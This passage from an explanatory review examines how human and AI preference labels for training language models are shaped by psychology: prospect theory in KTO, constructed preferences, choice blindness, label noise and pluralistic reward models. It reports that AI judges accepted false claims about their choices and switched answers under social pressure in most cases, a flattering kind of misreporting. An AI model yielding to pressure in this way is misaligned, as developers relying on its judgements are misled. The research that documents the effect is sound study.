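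The most useful results for testing the psychology come from changes to the formula. The researchers trained several versions on UltraFeedback and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
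| DPO's curve in place of the logistic | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight line in place of the logistic | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Undesirable answers weighted twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Desirable answers weighted twice as much | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The reference point helped a little and the S-shaped curve helped a lot, but loss aversion did not. The version that gave undesirable answers double weight, the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient, did much worse than the version with equal weights. These tests measure problem-solving, though, and the researchers suggest that more weight on undesirable answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

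### The weights and the curve

KTO's default weights are equal, so by default it has no loss aversion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* is therefore misleading when it describes the losses as asymmetric because of loss aversion.

Developers choose the weights to suit the task and the data, though the formula does allow unequal weights, as that 2026 overview says. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, a range they found by trial. If a dataset has one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, each desirable answer should therefore weigh 10 to 15 times as much as each undesirable one. This corrects for the imbalance in the dataset and leans slightly towards gains, the opposite of loss aversion. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise lists $c$ and the two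 weights as settings to tune, and neither paper's values come from measuring annotators.

The weights also differ from the coefficient in prospect theory because they depend on an answer's label, not on whether its implied reward is above or below the reference point. A desirable answer keeps the weight $w_D$ even when its reward is below that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a version with separate weights for later work.

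KTO differs more deeply from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments in what counts as an outcome. Their students considered dollars they might win or lose, whereas the outcome in KTO is a change in the model's probability of giving an answer, which the annotator never sees. This change would correspond to the annotator's reward if training had reached the ideal solution, but during training it mostly measures how far the model has moved. A user who gives a thumbs-up may be comparing the answer with what they expected, but KTO's reference point contains no information about that expectation.

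### Noisy labels and single ratings

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation for KTO's success, which doesn't depend on loss aversion. Answers far from the reference point have little effect on training, so KTO largely ignores an answer labelled desirable if the model has become very unlikely to produce it. This can help because the label may be wrong. DPO gives the most weight to the comparisons that the model gets most wrong. But KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, so the researchers expect DPO to do better when the data are clean and consistent.

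They also prove that KTO handles some disagreements between annotators better. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, but the old model gives A a probability of only 1%. With the usual DPO penalty of 0.1, the best DPO model gives A a probability of only 37%, because the penalty keeps it close to the old model. KTO's updates move the model towards A.

This proof requires equal weights. If undesirable answers weighed 2.25 times as much, the thumbs-down for A would count as 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 and the thumbs-up as 0.6. The first KTO update would then make A even less likely. In this example, loss aversion removes the advantage that is supposed to explain why KTO works.

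Researchers can also derive training on single ratings without prospect theory. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) starts from a classifier that predicts whether each answer received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scaled implied rewards of a chosen and a rejected answer, then for any threshold δ,

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\right) \le \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - \delta)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{r_l - \delta}\right)$$

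The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the classifier's loss on the two answers. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even if nobody compared the answers directly. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. For rewards of 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the bound falls from 1.36 at δ = 0 to 0.63 at δ = 2.

The threshold works much like KTO's reference point, but it is derived from the mathematics of classification, without any assumption about how people experience losses. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) also treats KTO as a way of classifying answers. Viewing KTO as classification doesn't explain the benefit of its S-shaped curve, since the classifier uses the same logarithmic curve as DPO. That benefit may come from tolerance of wrong labels.

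### Later comparisons and extensions

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method, EXPO, outperformed KTO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, although KTO had more settings to tune. The paper also warns that treating the reference point as a constant during each update could prevent KTO from converging. The comparison is modest evidence against KTO, since researchers often find that their own method wins, but it suggests that a training method can succeed without a value function from prospect theory.

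*MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) extends human-aware losses to safe control of continuous movement.

The most ambitious extension adds the distorted probabilities that KTO leaves out. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use them to explain why online training, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. They argue that a model's own answers better match people's impression of what it can produce. To imitate this with fixed data, they make two changes to existing methods:

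- Every few steps, they update the reference model to a recent version of the model in training.
- They limit how much the ratio between the two models' probabilities can count for each token, or piece of a word. In their experiments, the limits are 0.22 and 4.48.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With the two changes, offline training on the fixed data matched online training. For GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the modified offline version trained more than six times faster than the online one. The quality of the fixed data still mattered, because training on the answers to which the original model assigned the lowest probability gave significantly worse results.

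These results are useful but give only weak support to the psychological explanation. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which doesn't distort probabilities, though the limits were also needed to close the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that such limits are a special case of their theory, but they chose the values that trained best rather than measuring them in people. The changes also helped with mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, while generating new answers 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that the changes keep training stable when the data are out of date.

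### Measuring loss aversion about answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text, and ask which function would best describe those judgements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people distort probabilities in the same way for text as for money. They accept this assumption because their main aim is better training and because measuring people's perception of every possible output is infeasible. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it leaves the claim about human biases untested.

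*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) repeats Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on language models and attributes the models' human-like choices to the language they learned from. This could matter when a model replaces a human annotator, but the experiments test the models' own risky decisions, so they can't show how people judge answers.

Researchers could test directly for loss aversion about answers without covering every possible output. They could offer people a choice between an assistant that makes three errors in every report and one that makes either one error or five, with equal probability. People might prefer the first because they are loss-averse, or because five errors make a report useless. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could first accustom one group to reports with three errors and another to reports with six. For the second group, even five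 errors would be an improvement. If that group were more willing to take the risk, as the students were when every outcome became a gain, this would be evidence of loss aversion. The size of the difference could help to set the weights.

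## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

The models of choice so far all assume that people value the options before anyone asks them to choose, even if that value is noisy, hard to perceive or relative to a reference point. Psychologists and survey researchers have found many cases where this assumption is doubtful. An annotator who has never thought about how a chatbot should return a greeting still has to say which of two greetings is better.

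Someone with a stable preference already has a view and reports roughly the same one however and whenever they are asked. Someone with a constructed preference forms a view while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Someone with a non-attitude has no view but answers anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. A single click looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to repeat the question, change it or interfere with the answer to tell them apart.

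### Three classic experiments

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with similar average values. One pair was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Many students chose the safer bet but later set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The usual explanation is anchoring. Someone naming a price starts from the riskier bet's $16 prize and doesn't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it, while someone choosing between the bets thinks more about the chances. The pattern is too regular to be random error, and no single utility for each bet fits both answers. The students seem to have constructed a preference each time they were asked, using a different method for each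 question.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied non-attitudes using surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 1964 Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered more or less at random. If everyone else had a fixed opinion, the people answering at random would make up 70% of the sample, since 0.30 + 0.70 × ½ = 0.65.

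But the same figure would appear if everyone had a real leaning and gave the matching answer about 77% of the time, because 0.77² + 0.23² is also about 0.65. A third interview wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that just under half of people will take the same side all three times. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent. Random utility models make a similar assumption about annotators. Inconsistent answers alone therefore can't show that people lack a preference.

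In the third experiment, from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, and people noticed at the time in only 13% of these cases. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. This effect is called choice blindness. People detect more swaps, about 33% to 50%, when the question is a moral one. In follow-up studies, people's later choices shifted towards the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen.

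### How an answer can shift

Framing changes which considerations come to mind. People choose differently when a doctor says an operation has a 90% survival rate than when the doctor says it has a 10% death rate.

The order and position of options also affect which one people choose. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Developers can limit this effect by randomising where each answer appears. Suppose answer A is better than B by one point, and being on the right adds half a point. If A is always on the right, 82% of annotators choose it and the reward model learns a gap of 1.5. If positions are random, 72% choose it, close to the 73% who would do so if position had no effect.

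Anchoring also affects ratings. An annotator may judge later answers against the first one of the day, and rate a mediocre answer highly because the first was terrible. Fatigue may make an annotator choose less consistently, which lowers β, or rely more on cues such as length, which adds a bias.

The response format can change which answer people appear to prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Some of this disagreement may be due to ties, since two answers can easily get the same rating. But people also used different criteria in the two formats, giving higher ratings to denser answers while favouring accuracy in comparisons. When trained models were evaluated, those trained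 on comparisons beat those trained on ratings if judges compared answers, but not if judges rated them.

### The argument against RLHF

These findings suggest an argument against the standard way of training on preferences:

1. Training treats each response as a noisy reading of a stable utility.
2. Responses depend on the wording, format and timing of the question, and on the annotator's state.
3. The reward model therefore learns features of the elicitation as well as what people want.

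In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this argument. They say researchers should check whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them, but they don't claim that RLHF always fails. Annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the doubts are greatest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

The first premise fairly describes how developers use the scores, although a Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to choices regardless of what produced them. Good evidence supports the second premise in general, but there is less evidence about how large the effects are in annotation.

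The conclusion follows only if the effect favours something the reward model can detect in the text. The model's input doesn't include which side of the screen an answer was on or when the annotator judged it, so an effect of position or fatigue that is unrelated to the text mostly adds noise. But if fatigue makes annotators favour long answers, the reward model can learn to favour them too.

### Choice blindness among annotators

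Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the photograph experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer and presented it as the one the person had chosen. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps.

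One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But that was not the typical response:

| Reason given after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Referred to the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
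| Referred to the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

About a third of the reasons still described the original choice, so people often remembered something of it even when they didn't object. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The swap was also hard to detect because the page showed only one answer and no label. People can also forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked even if they had a good reason for picking it.

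Choice blindness doesn't corrupt training labels by itself, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and ordinary annotation uses the original choice as the label. The experiment is better evidence against relying on annotators' explanations, or their answers to a follow-up question, to confirm that they considered a choice. A more direct reason to doubt the labels is that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing ones only 56% of the time, although that may partly reflect differences between people.

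#### AI judges

Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and gave reasons, then received a message calmly thanking it for preferring the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

When the models first gave a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false attributions. DeepSeek R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. In the summary, Wu gives this increase without saying that it comes from one model. Six models still detected the switch almost perfectly without earlier reasons to refer to, so the broader claim that AI judges detect it only by shallow text matching doesn't fit all of them.

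Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the follow-up correctly identified the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error invalidated the test for two others. Developers don't usually argue with a judge during labelling, so the effect matters most when a judge's prompt reveals somebody's opinion.

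#### Reward models trained on reversed labels

In the third experiment, Wu reversed a share of the labels in the Anthropic dataset at random and trained reward models on the altered data. Wu assumed this share rather than taking it from the study of annotators. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required about 33%. Accuracy on the original labels fell much more slowly.

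We would expect this even from a perfect reward model. If annotators choose A with probability $p$, reversing a share $s$ of the labels changes that probability to $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Every preference moves towards 50%, but none changes direction until half the labels are reversed. The table compares this prediction, for a pair with a true gap of one point, with the fall in accuracy that Wu measured in the smaller model:

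| Labels reversed | Predicted gap | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Developers can compensate for a smaller gap by adjusting the penalty λ, so it is not necessarily harmful. Wu therefore also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, a test that depends only on how the model ranks them. Reversing labels reduced the benefit of picking. When 50% were reversed, the benefit disappeared, as it must, because such labels contain no information. The reward models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, which tends to happen even with meaningless scores because a larger set usually has a higher maximum.

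Errors on close calls did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the smaller model's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed those with the largest gaps. People's preferences are also likely to be weakest on close calls. But an annotator with no preference would get only about half of these pairs "wrong" by guessing, and Wu reversed all of them, so the test exaggerates the effect of non-attitudes.

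### Inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, and another 14 as constructed, because there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive. These figures cover only cases chosen for their inconsistency, and they depend on the researchers' view of what people can care about. Some of the changes may also have a simpler explanation, since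 PRISM participants could rate up to four answers together and a greeting might have looked better beside worse ones.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. This is good evidence that wording matters, but three pairs are too few to show how often it does.

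#### The 18.6% figure

The paper's most striking result is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of their ratings}}$$

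The annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases results towards leniency rather than adding neutral noise.

However, this measure doesn't compare repeated answers to the same question. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests at 90 each, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how much damage each could do. The second will tend to have the higher inconsistency score, but may just be judging case by case. Annotators who object to a whole theme would then appear stricter and more consistent, even if their preferences were no more stable than those of other annotators.

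The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators. The majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Some verdicts would probably change after removing any half of the annotators, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help. The choice of annotators therefore affects safety labels, but the excluded annotators may still have had real preferences.

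### Annotators under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if working conditions change many annotators' judgements in the same way. They suggest that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of annotations come from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such an answer by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

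$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose strained annotators provide 20% of the comparisons and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. On a pair that would otherwise have split evenly, 53% of the labels now favour the supportive answer, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is 3.3 when λ is 0.1. RL can therefore turn a small shift in the labels into a large shift in behaviour.

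Shared conditions also make the problem harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the estimate of the average shift less precise, but it doesn't make the shift larger.

All these numbers are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any annotators or models. The evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

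They contribute a plan to test the idea by giving models 200 prompts. A quarter would be about trauma, a quarter about loneliness, and the rest would be neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. They would then measure how early emotional validation appears in each answer and how much of it comes before any advice. A planned pilot would compare three stages of Tülu 3's training.

The pilot can test the measurements but not the explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons, so warmer answers after preference training could result from how GPT-4o rates answers. A developer could also have chosen a warm style. To test the explanation, researchers would need annotators' work histories or an experiment that varies their working conditions, with safeguards against causing distress.

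### What averaging removes

Defenders of RLHF can reply, correctly in principle, that random inconsistency averages out. If people choose at random in a share $q$ of comparisons, every preference's distance from 50% is multiplied by $1 - q$, but the order of the answers stays the same. A dataset with 30% random labels is therefore like one with 15% of its labels reversed. More comparisons can make up for the weaker signal.

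More comparisons make the biased 53% estimate in the strained-annotator example more precise, but they don't remove a shared shift like this one. The same is true of the systematic biases discussed earlier.

The distinction is less clear in practice because reward models learn from limited data. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed at random. This suggests that a reward model may rely more on simple cues when the labels are less informative. Giving suspect comparisons less weight can reduce the damage, but only if developers can identify them.

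One inexpensive check is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of an annotator's items, at least 20 items apart. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating questions can reveal unstable answers, and rewording them can reveal framing effects, but neither can show that one annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "comforting". To find this out, developers would have to interview annotators or analyse how groups interpret the same items.

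### When construction is orderly

A constructed preference can still be informative. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments changed their answers in a predictable direction, and a researcher who knew whether they were choosing or pricing could take that change into account. People with stable utilities can also make unstable choices when they perceive the options imprecisely, so a reversal doesn't prove that no preference existed before the question.

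Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be defensible, provided that the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object to treating it like a random answer or an effect of the wording, because developers should respond differently to each. Developers might discard the random answer, reword the misleading question, and keep the weak preference.

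If people consistently favour dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing, a model could learn both patterns, but developers would still have to decide which one the assistant should follow. They can't make that choice on statistical grounds alone. One reasonable approach is to rely on preferences collected in conditions closest to those in which the answer matters. For medical advice, a person who has had time to check the facts is a better guide than someone rating their hundredth answer of the day.

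### What the annotator's judgement is for

Much of the argument assumes that annotators report preferences that the system should satisfy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. InstructGPT's developers described their work this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for agreement with their own labels. In the evidence role, annotators help establish a fact, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system should behave, much as a jury has the right to reach a verdict.

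Coyne doesn't discuss constructed preferences, but they cause different problems in each role:

| Role | Suitable question | Effect of an unstable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound formal or excited? | The annotator misjudges what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | The annotator makes a factual error |
| Evidence about a community | Would people find this word offensive? | The developer may report a view that nobody holds |
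| Authority | Should the assistant take sides on a political dispute? | The decision may depend on how someone framed the question |

For the first two questions, annotators don't need preferences of their own. A pharmacist who checks a dose isn't expressing a taste, and developers can check the answer against a reference book. Unstable answers to these questions are still a problem, but an ordinary measurement problem. The argument from constructed preferences is much stronger when the aim is to learn what a community wants. Under the authority role, its strength depends on the procedure. Jurors can form their views during a trial without making the verdict illegitimate, but a verdict that changed with the order of two paragraphs would be hard to defend.

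The distinction may also explain some of the instability. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that such an instruction doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards. An annotator could switch between these from one question to the next and give inconsistent answers without changing their views.

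Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, with annotators and instructions suited to each. Someone must still decide how to weigh politeness against accuracy when the scores conflict. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, usually one that nobody has defended.

### Values and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target even when people have them. On their view, people form preferences from values and reasons, and a score records the preference but not the reasons for it. For example, a reader may prefer short answers because they are in a hurry. That preference no longer applies once they have an hour to spare, but the score does not record that it depended on being in a hurry.

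Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be placed on a single scale. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law. If the two had equal utility, a slightly higher salary in law should make law the better choice, yet the person may remain just as undecided. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the original indecision as a 50% chance of choosing either career. But if the person would choose the better-paid legal career over the original one 73% of the time, the model must predict that they would also choose it over music 73% of the time. They see no reason to call people irrational for lacking a complete ranking.

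Their alternative is to align a system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected could negotiate and accept. A good tutor, for example, helps a pupil work out the answers, even though the pupil may prefer to be given them. On this view, comparisons of chatbot answers are useful as judgements about what a good assistant would say, rather than as reports of what the annotator would enjoy.

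The proposal fits how people already judge doctors and teachers, but someone still has to ask people which standards they accept, and Converse found unstable answers to this sort of broad question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". People may well give more stable responses when they compare two concrete answers than when they are asked about principles. Discussion could improve people's answers about standards, but it could also give the most persuasive speakers too much influence.

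Standards also need interpretation. "Respect the patient's wishes" and "don't cause needless distress" conflict when a patient asks for a blunt prognosis, and developers would probably use examples and comparisons to teach a model how to balance them. Standards also risk paternalism, since whoever defines the role can overrule what a user asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a good assistant normally takes the user's wishes seriously, so preferences still count as one consideration among others. The tutor's refusal to supply answers seems justified because the pupil has come to learn, but it would be harder to justify refusing an adult who only wants the answer.

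## User models and differences between people

A tutor's refusal to give the answer may suit one person but not another. To treat them differently, a system needs a user model, a representation of each person that it updates during their interactions.

A user model contains a system's inferences about a particular person, which the system can revise as it learns more. If someone asks what a variable is, the system might infer that they are new to programming, then revise that inference if they ask about memory allocation a minute later. A stored conversation provides evidence for these inferences but isn't itself a user model. A demographic profile isn't one either, because although someone's age and country may help to predict what they want, these facts stay the same however many suggestions the person rejects. A choice rule also differs from a user model because it describes how people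 in general turn values into choices.

Standard RLHF has no user model. It pools everyone's choices and treats differences between people as noise. Suppose annotators compare a detailed answer, A, with a concise one, B, and 60% choose A. As with the 73 annotators earlier, everyone may be unsure and lean slightly towards A, or 60% may be certain that they want detail and 40% equally certain that they don't. Either answer will do in the first case, but in the second, an assistant that always gives A fails 40% of its users.

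### From stereotypes to editable models

In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian might. Grundy asked people to describe themselves in a few words and matched the words to stereotypes. The stereotypes supplied guesses about the person's tastes, each with a level of confidence. This gave the program a starting point when it had almost no information about someone. If the person turned down a book, Grundy asked why and revised its guesses.

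Tutoring programs model what a pupil knows. In knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, the program estimates the probability that a pupil has learned a skill, allowing for careless slips and lucky guesses. Suppose this probability is 40%, pupils who know the skill slip 10% of the time, and pupils who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the estimate rises to

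$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

After a wrong answer, the estimate falls to 8%. The program then raises it slightly, because the pupil may have learned something from the attempt.

Recommender systems usually learn tastes from behaviour. Many represent each viewer and each film as a list of numbers, then predict a rating by multiplying the two lists together. One number might correspond to a liking for slapstick, but nobody has to name it. This method works well for viewers with long histories but poorly for new viewers. Viewers also cannot see what the system has inferred about them. From the 1990s, Judy Kay and other researchers argued for "scrutable" user models, which people could inspect and correct. Language-model researchers have since returned to all of these ideas.

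### What repeated choices reveal

If each annotator votes once, no number of annotators can separate the two explanations of a 60/40 vote. Every new vote has a 60% chance of favouring A in either case. Asking the same people again does separate them:

| | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Gap learned by the Bradley–Terry model | 0.41 | 0.41 |
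| People who give the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Most real groups will fall between these extremes. If $p$ is a person's own probability of choosing A, and its average across people is 0.6, the chance that two answers from the same person match is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = 0.52 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The rate of matching answers therefore measures how much people differ. A rate of 76% gives a variance of 0.12, half the maximum. Half the annotators could be certain and half unsure, or 60% could choose A about 88% of the time and the rest about 18% of the time. More repetitions would help distinguish these cases, as long as people don't just repeat answers they remember.

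Developers rarely repeat questions, but they can look for a pattern in each annotator's choices across different ones. Annotators with a lasting preference for concise answers will tend to choose them on many prompts, whereas annotators who were merely unsure will not. Checking for this pattern requires a record of who made each choice. Without one, researchers face the same problem as Bakshi and colleagues, who could not separate a similarity effect from differences between voters in Chatbot Arena.

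Training also makes the mistake larger. With a penalty λ of 0.1, the ideal solution of the RLHF objective turns a gap of 0.41 into odds of about 58 to 1. A model that previously gave each answer half the time would then give A 98% of the time, even if 40% of people dislike it.

### One score for mixed preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator was following, and momentary errors of judgement. The term therefore covers both disagreement and noise.

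They prove that a single score fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for every rival it beats on every ballot. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The reason is visible in the training loss. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores must predict the right total number of wins for each answer $a$:

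$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Raising an answer's score raises every term on the left, so the answer with the most wins has the highest score.

Suppose the dataset also contains C, a copy of the concise answer B with its last line missing. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60% who want detail rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% who want brevity rank them B, C, A. Solving the equation gives these scores:

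| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B, concise | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C, damaged copy of B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B receives the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. The result is defensible, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of people rank A last, but it is harder to defend how the result depends on which other options are in the data. With only A and B, A would have scored higher. Adding a bad copy of B reversed the order, although no annotator changed their preferences.

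The rule can also reward dishonesty. If the people who want detail claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Crowdworkers who compare random pairs have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American award for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. They also warn against giving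 too much influence to people with the most extreme preferences. If the hidden context acts like independent and identically distributed noise on every answer, the scores do rank answers by average utility.

#### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, it gives answer $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

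$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

A wide distribution indicates that an answer's value depends on information the reward model doesn't have. The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. The method had therefore detected that the annotators' instructions were missing from the mixed data. Choosing answers by the low end of their distributions also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers that jailbreak prompts had drawn from a chatbot.

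A wide distribution is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Thurstone's random errors also count as hidden context, so an answer that everyone finds hard to judge can look the same as one that people disagree about. Even when people do disagree, an assistant can't tell from the spread which kind of person it is talking to.

### How much people differ in PRISM

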